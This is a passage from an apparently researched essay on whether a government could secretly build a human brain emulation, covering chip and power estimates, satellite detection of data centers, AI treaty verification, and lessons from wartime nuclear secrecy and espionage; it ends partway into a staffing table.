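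The number of chips needed depends mostly on memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so one to three petabytes would fill 12,500 to 37,500 of them. Counting synapses gives a similar estimate. The human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and a program might store 20 bytes for each, covering its strength, the neuron it contacts and some record of recent activity. That comes to 3.4 petabytes, which would fill a little over 40,000 H100s. If modelers could drop the weakest three quarters of the synapses, about 10,000 H100s would be enough, but nobody has shown that a brain model would still work after that.

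A different way of running the model gives much higher estimates. In their more detailed scenario, Zanichelli and colleagues advance the simulation 10,000 times a second and update every synapse at every step. This takes 14 billion billion operations a second, 98% of them spent on synapses. The chips' circuits for the dense arithmetic of AI are little use here, because brain wiring is sparse and irregular. An H100 can do about 67 trillion operations a second on its general-purpose circuits, so the model would need about 209,000 H100s. These would still spend most of their time waiting for data, because reading 16 bytes per synapse at every step means moving 27 exabytes a second, the combined memory speed of some nine million H100s. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the world's stock at just over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026.

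Most of that work would be wasted, because cortical neurons fire only a few times a second and nearly all the updates would change nothing. A program that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives needs far less arithmetic and traffic, so memory is again the limit. The estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 chips assumes that this method works across thousands of machines, and it leaves out any biology beyond neurons and synapses that turns out to matter.

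*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 megawatts. At that rate, 10,000 to 40,000 chips would draw 13 to 52 megawatts. The research institute Epoch AI maps AI data centers from satellite images and public records, and its *Methodology* adds 14% for other computing equipment, then 20% to 40% for cooling and losses. With these additions, the chips and their supporting equipment would need about 15 to 60 megawatts, and the whole site perhaps 18 to 83. Running every synapse at every step on 209,000 chips would take more than 270 megawatts before any of those additions.

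These figures should fall over time. *Mechanisms to Verify* reports that chips do about 1.6 times more work per watt each year. Memory per chip has also been growing, and it matters more here than speed. This makes the H100-equivalent a slightly misleading unit, since Epoch AI calculates it from how fast a chip does 8-bit arithmetic.

In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 GPUs. According to Schons, the model ran at 1/120 of natural speed and covered about five minutes of brain time, which must have taken around ten hours. It had about 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real number, and the researchers guessed its wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. Schons attributes the slowness mainly to communication between chips, which the estimates leave out. Each chip kept waiting for messages from the others, so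 20,000 chips with enough memory might still be too slow. At 1/120 speed, an emulated person would take four months to live through a day. A government that only wanted to know whether emulation worked might accept that speed, but it would be too slow for one that wanted emulated scientists to work for it.

### An emulation seen from space

This is a small load by the standards of AI companies. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest known AI data center, with 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. A 40,000-chip emulation would use less than 3% of that capacity. The 99 sites Epoch AI covers total 15.7 gigawatts. A government could run the program in a small part of a data center used for something else, and the site's electricity bill would hardly change.

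A building made just for one emulation would still be easy to see. Huawei has a data center building of about the right size in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the first building there at 19,000 H100-equivalents and 42 megawatts, at a cost of $1.6 billion. Satellite images show crews clearing the land in October 2023 and the structure complete by February 2025. Epoch AI dates the start of operations to June 2025, partly from colored smears in images of the cooling towers, which suggested that the fans were turning. Images from March 2026 show what looks like water vapor above some of the towers, a sign that they were still running.

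But Epoch AI knew where to look. Land clearing at Horinger followed an official ceremony, and company disclosures helped Epoch AI estimate the number of chips. Its searches usually begin with announcements, news stories and databases. It then checks the images for three features that distinguish a data center from a warehouse: outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. By December 3, 2026, it estimated that it had covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30% to 79%), up from 15% in November 2025, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported. Epoch AI says that some sites will be too obscure for it to find, and that many centers under 100 megawatts "could add up to significant levels of AI compute". All the estimates above for an emulation are under 100 megawatts, except the 209,000-chip one.

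This doesn't mean that half of the world's AI chips are hidden, because Epoch AI is a small nonprofit that concentrates on the largest sites and on the United States, and mostly skips data centers that opened before 2024. An intelligence agency has more analysts and better pictures, and can use intercepts to decide where to point its satellites.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is more pessimistic about finding unknown sites. The study concentrates on data centers of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, since smaller ones may sit in existing buildings or in cities and lack the usual visible features. It finds that satellite images work well for following construction but poorly for discovering data centers or judging what goes on in finished ones. Images can reveal a lot when analysts already know the location. The company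 building a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, said in April 2025 that its steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed parts of the foundations still missing. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines when the permits covered 15. Local critics had commissioned that flight, which they could not have done over a foreign military base.

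### What verification researchers expect to find

The most careful work on hidden data centers comes from research on how states might verify an international agreement on AI. This research mostly concerns AI training, but a hall of GPUs running a brain emulation would look the same from outside. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and might miss smaller ones. Finding hidden capacity becomes intractable as the threshold falls. On this estimate, an emulation is just large enough to detect, but two or three more years of gains in chip efficiency could take the low end of the estimate well below the threshold.

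The 10-megawatt threshold and Epoch AI's warning about sites under 100 megawatts can both be true. A satellite can photograph the cooling units of a 10-megawatt center, but someone still has to pick that building out of all the others in a country and then work out whether it is one of the hundreds of centers with ordinary uses. *How to Catch a GPU* quotes an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which counts only those that somebody has labeled as data centers.

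Sales records could also reveal the computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes on enforcement, argues that even classified government programs will probably have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. This is a fair argument if a treaty requires sellers to disclose their sales, but without one, observers have to rely on estimates. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. The other 4.5 million had no identified owner, and a 40,000-chip emulation would need less than one percent of them. A country that made its own chips could also supply the program without any import to trace.

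Several researchers doubt that outside observation would be enough. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six main layers of checking. Three use features of the chips or devices attached to them, which a state would have to allow. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and espionage. The paper classes satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements. A state running a secret program outside any treaty would allow neither the hardware checks nor the interviews, which would leave a rival with spies and perhaps a worried employee.

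In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues also think that one state can, on its own, learn the broad outlines of another's activities, such as its investments in computing and power. It can't reliably learn in detail what the computers are doing, so they want checks that both sides agree to. If they are right, a rival could count a government's GPUs fairly well and still not know that some of them were running a model of a brain.

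### The case of Beijing Military City

A large Chinese construction site shows how much this leaves to guesswork. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's military was building a complex of about 1,500 acres, some 30 kilometers southwest of Beijing. AsiaNews (2025), relaying the report, said that American officials expected it to serve as a wartime command center at least ten times the size of the Pentagon. Straight Arrow News' *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon* added that intelligence officers thought it could be a "doomsday" bunker for a nuclear war. Both interpretations were based on satellite images and whatever else the officials knew.

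In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggested that the same site could also house a giant data center for developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. He argued that the site is enormous, that it appears to have underground construction, and that a military headquarters would explain the heavy security. He also thought training would go faster on one large campus than on several scattered ones.

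These points show that the site would suit such a program, but not that one exists. Webster admitted that a preliminary look, which he called non-specialist, had found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there. He added that a government committed to a covert program would try to conceal the evidence. If a lack of evidence fits the theory as well as evidence would, the pictures can't count against it. *Mechanisms to Verify* similarly says that methods of detecting underground construction may not be able, by themselves, to distinguish a data center from other underground structures.

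Webster's theory is more testable than he suggests, because it involves hundreds of thousands or millions of GPUs. A million H100s would draw about 1.3 gigawatts, and analysts could look for power lines, substations and cooling towers large enough to support them. If none appeared after several years, the theory would look weak. The same test would be almost useless for detecting a brain emulation, which would need 15 to 60 megawatts, at most a twentieth as much. A command center ten times the size of the Pentagon might use that much power for its own computers, lighting and ventilation.

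## Would missing scientists and missing papers reveal it?

If a government pulled all its brain mappers out of public science at once, foreign specialists would probably notice within a year or two. If it withheld only a few key results and let the same people keep publishing, perhaps nobody would notice. American physicists tried both kinds of secrecy with nuclear fission in 1940, and historians know a good deal about who noticed. A modern program would also be harder to hide if it needed a large staff, which depends on how much of the proofreading can be automated.

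### A field small enough to count

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The total is at most 5,000 if neighboring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software are included. They point out that in so small a community one person's "presence or absence" can change the direction of the field. An analyst could start a list of people to watch with the 39 people thanked by name in their acknowledgments, including Viren Jain of Google, Jianfeng Feng of Fudan University in Shanghai, and Ed Boyden of MIT, a co-inventor of expansion microscopy.

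Most of these people leave a steady public trail of papers, conference talks, grants, code, shared datasets and job changes. Many also announce their plans. In December 2024 Payne wrote that E11 Bio planned to increase the volume it images about tenfold each year and reach a whole mouse brain within five years. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish, scanned the same animal's brain, and released a benchmark in March 2025. According to Schons, they expected to finish the wiring diagram in 2026. If a group like that stopped publishing, the laboratories waiting for its data would ask why, probably long before any intelligence service did.

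People also leave science for ordinary reasons, so an observer would need to know the normal rate. Suppose one researcher in twenty stops publishing each year because of retirement, illness or a job at a company that doesn't publish. That makes 25 departures a year from the core group of 500. A secret program that hired 50 people from that group in one year would triple the number of departures. If it hired them from the wider pool of 5,000 instead, where 250 people leave each year anyway, departures would rise by only a fifth. In a country with 60 of the core experts, hiring 50 would nearly empty the field, and foreign colleagues could notice without statistics.

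The teams are also international. E11 Bio developed its method with laboratories at MIT, the Crick Institute in London, the Max Planck Society in Germany and the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England. Researchers in Austria developed LICONN with colleagues at Google. A scientist who dropped out of such a team would have co-authors abroad who shared unfinished work with them and knew their habits.

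China is harder to judge. Its most visible emulation work is in computing, where Fudan's human-scale simulation and the later one in Shenzhen are the largest of their kind. Chinese laboratories have also traced axons across whole mouse and macaque brains, but at resolutions too coarse to show synapses. The finished synapse-level maps and the best-known tracing tools come mainly from American and European groups. A Chinese program might therefore need to bring mappers home from those groups, and their former colleagues in Boston or Frankfurt would talk about their leaving.

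### The physicists' silence

*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) traces how American physicists came to censor themselves. Early in 1939, weeks after news of uranium fission reached New York, the Hungarian refugee Leo Szilard asked Enrico Fermi to keep fission research secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be careful, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen.

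By the end of March, Szilard and his friends had a plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. The leading British physicists agreed, as did Niels Bohr, though he had doubts. Frédéric Joliot, in Paris, refused because he disliked secrecy on principle and thought others would publish anyway, which might cost his group funding for its work on nuclear power. He had also read that an American news service had reported neutrons from fission, although those were a harmless kind. He cabled that his opinion was "to publish now". His group's next paper, in April 1939, estimated that each split nucleus releases between three and four neutrons, and helped start official research in Britain and Germany.

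The number mattered because each neutron could split another nucleus, so anything much above one might sustain a chain reaction.

After this failure, physicists began holding back papers one at a time. In February 1940 Szilard asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing his calculations for a nuclear reactor. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons, which makes it a good material for slowing neutrons in a reactor, and a senior colleague persuaded Fermi not to publish the measurement. Louis Turner of Princeton withheld a paper that described the route to plutonium, though he didn't quite realize that it did.

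Weart thinks publishing the carbon figure might have changed the course of the war. German scientists later measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, the rare heavy form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. None of these missing papers seems to have alerted anyone abroad, since foreign physicists had no reason to expect them.

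General silence came a few months later. On June 15, 1940, the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had made neptunium, the first step toward plutonium. They had not seen the connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had already proposed censorship that April, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official account of the bomb project. He now wrote to journal editors, and within weeks his committee was reading every American paper on fission before publication. It let harmless papers through, and the editors published the withheld ones only in 1946 (APS News, 2024).

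### What Flyorov inferred

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. The American journals carried no response. The bookseller and blogger Ptak quotes a claim that this lack of response helped convince the Soviets that America was developing a bomb. The American weapons physicist Herbert York attributed the claim to a Soviet colleague. Ptak says another possible reason for the lack of response is that Stalin had signed a pact with Hitler the year before.

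Flyorov joined the army in 1941. According to the biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he kept following uranium research as a lieutenant in an air reconnaissance squadron, and noticed that foreign articles on it had stopped. He concluded that the work had become secret and that other countries were building an atomic bomb. He wrote to his former teacher Igor Kurchatov, to Sergei Kaftanov, who oversaw science for the wartime government, and, in April 1942, to Stalin. He told Kaftanov that the first state with a nuclear bomb could dictate terms to the world.

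Flyorov was right, but partly by luck. The silence began in the summer of 1940, when physicists were censoring themselves and the American government's uranium committee was doing almost nothing. Roosevelt did not tell his science adviser Vannevar Bush to go ahead with exploring a bomb until October 1941. If Flyorov had drawn the same conclusion in the autumn of 1940, he would have been wrong.

The secrecy extended beyond fission. TIME's *Science Hush-Hushed* (1942) reported that technical journals had shrunk by as much as half, that physicists had presented 50 papers at a meeting that usually heard 150 or more, and that nearly three quarters of them were doing military work. Another wartime item in TIME reported that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret. A reader could attribute almost any missing paper to work on radar or explosives. Flyorov could infer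 more from the missing papers because he knew exactly which results to expect and already believed that a bomb was possible.

His letter may not have changed much. A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible had reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941, six months before he wrote to Stalin. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian explains that Moscow did not act on the report at first because German troops were nearing the city and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. More intelligence arrived, and Stalin ordered a research project on September 28, 1942. In a 1995 review of Holloway's history for The New York Review of Books, Rudolf Peierls, who had worked on the British bomb calculations, wrote that it was unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*,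 also credit secret intelligence with raising the Kremlin's interest.

The case shows that a specialist can detect a secret program from missing papers, but that his government may not act until a spy confirms it. There would be no general wartime secrecy to conceal a peacetime emulation program. If one country's connectomics papers stopped while its physics and chemistry papers continued, the gap would be much easier to interpret than the one Flyorov saw. But someone abroad would have to take emulation as seriously as he took the bomb.

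### Could a state avoid leaving a gap?

A state already closed to outsiders would have fewer publicly known scientists whose disappearance they could notice. Holloway writes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) that in the late 1940s the United States knew very little about Soviet progress toward a fission bomb. It had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb project before the first test in August 1953. Stalin's purges had made contact between Soviet and Western scientists nearly impossible from 1937, so there was no regular contact whose end Westerners could have noticed.

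Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet nuclear weapons laboratory, had earned his doctorate at Cambridge under Ernest Rutherford and published on chain reactions in 1939 and 1940. Holloway thinks that outsiders did not learn of his role until the 1980s. This is the strongest evidence against relying on missing scientists, since Khariton was the sort of person an analyst would have put on a list of scientists to watch. The Americans assumed that the Soviets were working on nuclear weapons but couldn't tell how far the work had got.

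No major country's brain research is as closed today as Soviet physics was then. To copy that isolation, a government would have to withdraw its scientists from international work years before the program needed them, and the withdrawal would be visible. Isolation also slows research. Even before the war, Soviet nuclear physicists were frustrated by how late Western results reached them.

Scientists abroad would be less likely to notice if a state trained new people at home, because they wouldn't know the students. The Soviet Union had done this in physics, where a single Leningrad institute produced most of the bomb project's leading scientists, but building that community took about two decades. Schons thinks emulation depends on tacit knowledge that takes years or decades of hands-on work to acquire, such as how to stain a large block of brain evenly. The students would have to learn this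 from the few people who have it, and those teachers are already well known.

Students would also have to give up the publications on which a scientific career depends. Szilard saw this problem in 1939 and suggested paying extra salary to physicists who stayed silent before they had made a name for themselves. A government could easily afford that. Replacing outside criticism would be harder, since scientists who publish learn from outsiders where they have gone wrong.

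The most promising way to hide the program would be to let established scientists keep publishing lesser work. Breit's committee did something similar when it approved harmless papers for publication. Slow journals also help. *TIME* observed in 1942 that much of the research then appearing had been finished a year earlier. Scientists who join a secret program can therefore seem active for a while after they stop doing open research.

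But somebody has to decide which results are harmless. McMillan and Abelson were excellent scientists, yet they published a step toward plutonium without recognizing it. Harmless results would be even harder to identify in emulation, because nobody yet knows which biological details matter. A paper on how to infer a synapse's strength from its shape could look like routine neuroscience and turn out to be the missing part of a functional model. Scientists who published only trivial papers after years of important ones would also puzzle their colleagues, though a decline in quality is much weaker evidence than a halt in publishing.

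The program would benefit from other researchers' openness. In 1940 Khariton and his colleague Yakov Zeldovich based their calculation of how much uranium a bomb needs on a paper that Peierls had published in Britain after wondering whether he should. An emulation program could take most of its methods from the open literature, including those of E11 Bio, a nonprofit that intends to share its methods with researchers everywhere. The program would then need to hire fewer of the people who invented them, and the rest would go on publishing.

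### How much labor proofreading takes

Until recently, proofreading alone would have made a secret program impossible to staff. Wellcome puts the manual work for one mouse brain at about 100,000 person-years, which accounts for the $7 billion to $21 billion quoted earlier. Payne says proofreading makes up more than 95% of the cost of such a project. At 2,000 working hours a year, Wellcome's estimate comes to a little under three hours for each of the mouse brain's 70 million neurons. At that rate, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 250 billion hours.

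Even that may be too low, since Schons gives 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. The difference may come from how much of each long, branching axon the proofreaders follow. Human neurons are also generally larger than mouse neurons. The table applies both rates to both brains, with and without the eightyfold reduction in proofreading time that Schons reports for Google's PATHFINDER.

| Proofreading rate | Time per neuron | Mouse brain, person-years | Human brain, person-years | Staff to finish a human brain in ten years |
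|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome, by hand | 2.9 hours | 100,000 | 123 million | 12 million |
| Schons, by hand | 40 hours | 1.4 million | 1.7 billion | 170 million |
| Wellcome, cut eightyfold | 2 minutes | 1,250 | 1.5 million | 150,000 |
| Schons, cut eightyfold | 30 minutes | 17,500 | 22 million | 2.2 million |

PATHFINDER saves labor with a neural network trained on thousands of reconstructions checked by people. For each proposed join between two fragments, the network scores whether the result has the branching, curvature and proportions of a real neuron, and rejects implausible joins. At the lower rate, 125 people, about as many as work in a large laboratory, could proofread a mouse brain in ten years. A human brain would still need 150,000 people over the same period. PATHFINDER's reported speed implies nine million working years for a human brain, which falls between the table's last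 two rows.

E11 Bio's barcodes address the same problem by labeling neurons before the software starts. Its pilot study used 18 protein tags. Each is either present or absent in a given neuron, so there are 2 to the power of 18, or 262,144, possible combinations. Giving every neuron its own code would take at least 27 tags in a mouse brain and at least 37 in a human brain. Fewer might be enough, because it matters most that tangled neighbors have different codes. Payne expects the full method, including cheaper microscopes and software, to cut the cost of a mouse connectome at least a hundredfold. But cells must make the tags while they are alive, so the method would help a secret program much more with mice and monkeys than with people.

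If 1,000 people proofread a human brain over ten years, they would have less than one second for each neuron, so they would have to work about 150 times faster than in the most favorable PATHFINDER row. Proofreading is therefore unlikely to expose a human scan, since a program would have no reason to begin one until software could do nearly all the checking, and by then the staff would be small. Proofreaders also wouldn't be missed at conferences, because they need training and patience but not a scientific reputation.

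### Who would still have to know

The imaging and tissue work would take several hundred technicians, even with light microscopes, but most of them would not need to know that the goal was an emulation. The scientists who design the chemistry, the microscopes and the models would be much more likely to guess. The open project that mapped a cubic millimeter of mouse cortex had more than 150 scientists, so a secret program of the same kind might need a similar number who understood roughly what it was for.

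AI could reduce that number. By 2026, AI agents can write and test much of the software for aligning images, tracing neurons and fitting models, work that earlier projects gave to teams of specialists. A government that used them would recruit fewer programmers from the open field, so fewer people would stop publishing. The government would need to run the model on its own computers, since a foreign company could otherwise see the work.

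Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process, because its dozens of steps depend on one another, and chemistry and physics limit the speed of many of them. Tissue takes days to swell however well the software performs. This also matters for secrecy. AI agents can take over much of the programming long before machines can take over the staining, cutting and microscope building, so the people hardest for a program to replace are those who know how to handle brain tissue and build the instruments. A foreign analyst would learn more from several of them leaving public science in the same country within a year or two than from a much larger number of programmers leaving.

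## How far did secrecy work in the Manhattan Project?

The American atomic bomb project kept its purpose from the public, from most of Congress and, as far as historians know, from Germany and Japan. It failed to keep the secret from the Soviet Union, which had agents in the Los Alamos laboratory while scientists there were still designing the plutonium bomb. The army hid a far larger operation than a light-microscope emulation program would need, but it did so in wartime, against enemies with almost no spies in the country. An emulation program would need a laboratory much like Los Alamos, where people inside could give the secret away.

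### How Groves kept the secret

General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, took charge of the project in September 1942. *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's official history (Gosling, 2010), puts spending by the end of the war at about $2.2 billion. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, which reproduces part of that history, puts the peak workforce at about 130,000. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives a more exact peak of 125,310 in June 1944, based on a once-secret personnel report. Because turnover was high, Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945. At least about 360,000 of them had therefore already left, and they still knew whatever they had seen there.

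Groves, who directed the project, kept most workers from knowing what they were making. He called compartmentalization "the very heart of security", according to Wellerstein's *The Manhattan Project*. At the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, operators turned dials when the readings on their panels changed. Nobody had told them that they were steering streams of uranium ions to collect the rare isotope needed for a bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and no one could travel between sites without Groves's permission.

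In 1945 *Life* magazine estimated that perhaps a thousand people knew the work involved atoms, and that no more than a few dozen understood the whole project. PBS's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* repeats the estimate, but a thousand looks too low. Los Alamos alone had more than 2,500 people at the end of the war, and its scientists knew they were designing a bomb. Even if 5,000 people knew the purpose, that would be only about 1% of everyone who worked on the project.

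The largest sites were remote. The army took 59,000 acres at Oak Ridge and nearly half a million around Hanford, in Washington State, where reactors made plutonium. Oak Ridge was a closed city of 75,000 people by September 1945, and even children wore badges. Gosling puts its electricity use at one-seventh of all the power produced in the country, while Wellerstein puts it at about 1%. The lower figure is much more plausible, because one-seventh would have been several times the output of Hoover Dam. Even 1% would have been around 300 megawatts, several times what a human emulation would probably need.

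The project also used hundreds of smaller sites, some in cities. In Dayton, Ohio, it turned a former playhouse into a plant for making polonium, a highly radioactive metal, without the neighbors' knowledge. The Dayton plant is a closer precedent than Oak Ridge for hiding a hall of light microscopes.

Officials hid the money too. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, warned Roosevelt that defending the budget before a congressional committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes how the early funds came from money the president could spend at his own discretion. Officials turned away inquisitive members of Congress, including Senator Harry Truman. Representative Albert Engel threatened to raise the matter on the floor of the House, but eventually backed down. Officials later told a few politicians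 about the project so that they could approve further spending and keep their colleagues quiet. The final cost was five times Bush's first estimate of $400 million.

On June 28, 1943, Byron Price, the director of the Office of Censorship, asked editors not to mention atom smashing, atomic energy or atomic fission. His note went to 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and every radio station in the country, according to New York Review of Science Fiction's *Beyond "Deadline"* (2017). It also alerted them to the government's concern about the subject. Compliance was voluntary. The government could prosecute a scientist or soldier who gave defense secrets to a newspaper, but the censors had no legal power over newspapers, according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*.

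Recruits had to pass background checks. By 1942 the FBI was receiving 110,000 name-check requests a month for the military as a whole, and Wellerstein says that Oak Ridge and Hanford rejected a huge number of applicants. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Major John Lansdale ran a counterintelligence group called the Investigation Review Branch, which in practice answered to Groves. Security officers listened to telephone calls and read mail.

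Project officials also followed up gossip. Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) quotes the project's internal history, which lists more than 1,500 investigations of loose talk or leaks from September 1943 onward, as well as about 100 suspected espionage cases and 200 suspected sabotage cases. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the "devastating energy" in tiny quantities of uranium-235. Agents traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless.

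### Who found out

The Germans and Japanese had a good chance to learn about Los Alamos in March 1944, when the *Cleveland Press* ran a story headlined "Forbidden City". Its columnist John Raper had heard about the place while on vacation in New Mexico. He named Los Alamos, put its population at 5,000 to 6,000, identified the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its director, and repeated stories of huge explosions and a rumor about a beam that could stop aircraft engines. Wellerstein (2013), in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, thinks a spy interested in nuclear weapons would have found these details together worth following up.

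Groves had Raper investigated and considered having him drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties. The censors stopped *Time* from running a related story. If Germany or Japan noticed the article, neither seems to have done much about it.

Wellerstein argues that Germany did not discover the project because Axis intelligence in the United States was "largely stillborn". Germany had also reviewed its own uranium research in early 1942 and decided that a bomb was possible but too slow and expensive to matter in a war it expected to win soon. German planners therefore had less reason to suspect that someone else was building one. Their ignorance is weak evidence that Groves's secrecy system worked, because no capable Axis spy service was testing it.

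Within the United States, the project hid its purpose better than its existence. After a Cleveland newspaper ran a story about the project, the military commander of Los Alamos wrote to Groves that thousands of local construction workers had been employed there and that Santa Fe was full of rumors. The former director of the boys' school on the site had told him that everyone in town knew about some sort of scientific project. The townspeople's curiosity had faded after several months without news. History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* cites Wellerstein's view that the army's work on an atomic super-weapon was something of an "open secret" among Washington insiders before Hiroshima. But most members of Congress voted to fund the project without knowing its purpose.

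The Soviet Union did much better. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist physicist who had fled to Britain, was passing information by 1942 while working on the British bomb program. He joined Los Alamos with a group of British scientists in 1944 and worked on implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by squeezing a ball of the metal with explosives. According to the laboratory history page *Spies*, he gave his courier, Harry Gold, sketches of Fat Man, the implosion bomb later dropped on Nagasaki.

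Theodore Hall, an American physicist of about 19, approached the Communist Party's office in New York in October 1944. He then gave a writer for a Soviet newspaper a report on the scientists at Los Alamos and the basic science of implosion (Nuclear Museum). Both Hall and Fuchs volunteered (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2020). David Greenglass, an army machinist, spied at the request of his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Historians confirmed a fourth spy, the army technician Oscar Seborer, only in 2019 (Carr and McGehee, 2021, *The fourth atomic spy*).

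The Soviets had a description of implosion well before the first American test in July 1945. On August 29, 1949, they successfully tested a bomb similar to Fat Man. In *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*, Gibson (2025) credits the Los Alamos spies with making that success possible.

Historians commonly guess that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. In *Why spy?*, Wellerstein (2015) argues that the saving is hard to measure because Soviet scientists did not fully trust the stolen information and repeated the work themselves. Most of the labor in a first bomb goes into making uranium-235 or plutonium, and though spies supplied some information about that, the Soviets had to work out most of it on their own. Wellerstein adds that well-informed generals such as Groves never expected to deny other countries the bomb forever, but wanted to make it slower and more expensive to get. By that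 standard, secrecy about the plants may have achieved something even though secrecy about the design had failed.

Groves's security officers did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos. In 1944, officials wrote in the project's internal history that their prompt action had prevented the loss of "any substantial amount" of information (Aftergood 2014). According to a blog at Pace University, American codebreakers first read a Soviet cable about the project in the summer of 1946, and it was a December 1944 message listing scientists who worked there. Klaus Fuchs, one of the Los Alamos spies, went on spying until 1949. A government running an emulation program might likewise believe its secret was safe for years after a rival had learned it.

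### What compartmentalization cost

Some participants later argued that too much secrecy, too early, had slowed American fission research even before Groves arrived. A better-documented case involves the navy. Roosevelt had ordered that the bomb be an army project and that the navy stay out of its deliberations. Meanwhile, the physicist Philip Abelson was enriching uranium for the navy by thermal diffusion, which uses a temperature difference to separate the isotopes. Groves had no up-to-date information on this work until Oppenheimer wrote to him in late April 1944, when Groves's own enrichment plants were in serious trouble. Groves sent a team to look, then gave a contractor ninety days to build a plant with 2,142 separating columns, compared with 100 in Abelson's plant.

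The new plant raised the proportion of uranium-235 only from 0.72% to 0.86%, but this gave the other plants better material to start from. Secrecy was only part of the reason for the delay. Bush and his deputy had received reports on Abelson's method in 1942 and judged it too slow, and a review in 1943 had recommended expanding the work but not relying on it. Still, Groves might have reconsidered sooner if people in the two programs had been talking to each other.

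It is hard to say how many months compartmentalization added to the project in total. Wellerstein thinks a few more months' delay could easily have left the United States without a bomb before an invasion of Japan or the end of the war, so even a modest slowdown could have mattered. Secrecy also saved time in some ways. Gosling points out that it let Groves make decisions with little regard for normal politics. He could build full-scale plants before anyone had run a pilot, and no outside critic could demand that he wait.

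Los Alamos was different because Oppenheimer asked for a compromise. The project's scientists had been scattered among universities, and many felt that their work was poorly coordinated. He proposed one isolated laboratory where they could talk freely to each other while the army guarded the outside, and Groves agreed. Oppenheimer held weekly colloquia where scientists discussed problems across departments, which he insisted was necessary for the difficult problems. Harris (2021) notes in *How nuclear information has been hidden*, a review of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, that many physicists also disliked the secrecy on principle.

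The laboratory needed this openness most in the summer of 1944. Its scientists had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another inside a gun barrel, but plutonium samples from a reactor turned out to contain an isotope that gave off too many stray neutrons. The bomb would have blown itself apart before much of the plutonium could react. Implosion was the only promising alternative, and it required shaped explosives to go off almost simultaneously around a metal sphere. Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion, merging several divisions into mixed groups. Physicists could not have made it work without explosives specialists, metallurgists and electrical engineers who knew what the others were trying to do.

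This arrangement made disloyalty more damaging. Tighter compartments might have limited what Hall or Greenglass could report, but they would have done little to stop Fuchs, because implosion was his job. In his confession he described dividing his mind into two "compartments", one for friendships and one for spying. His colleagues were astonished to learn of his spying.

### Dividing an emulation program

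The table applies Groves's system to the light-microscope program described earlier. The staff figures are rough, and those for recording and for joining the parts are guesses based on the number of microscopes and the size of the open mouse cortex project.

| Stage | Staff | What workers would have to know | Would they need to know the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving, cutting and swelling tissue | 140 technicians, plus hospital staff | That the tissue is human brain, and how to treat it | No |
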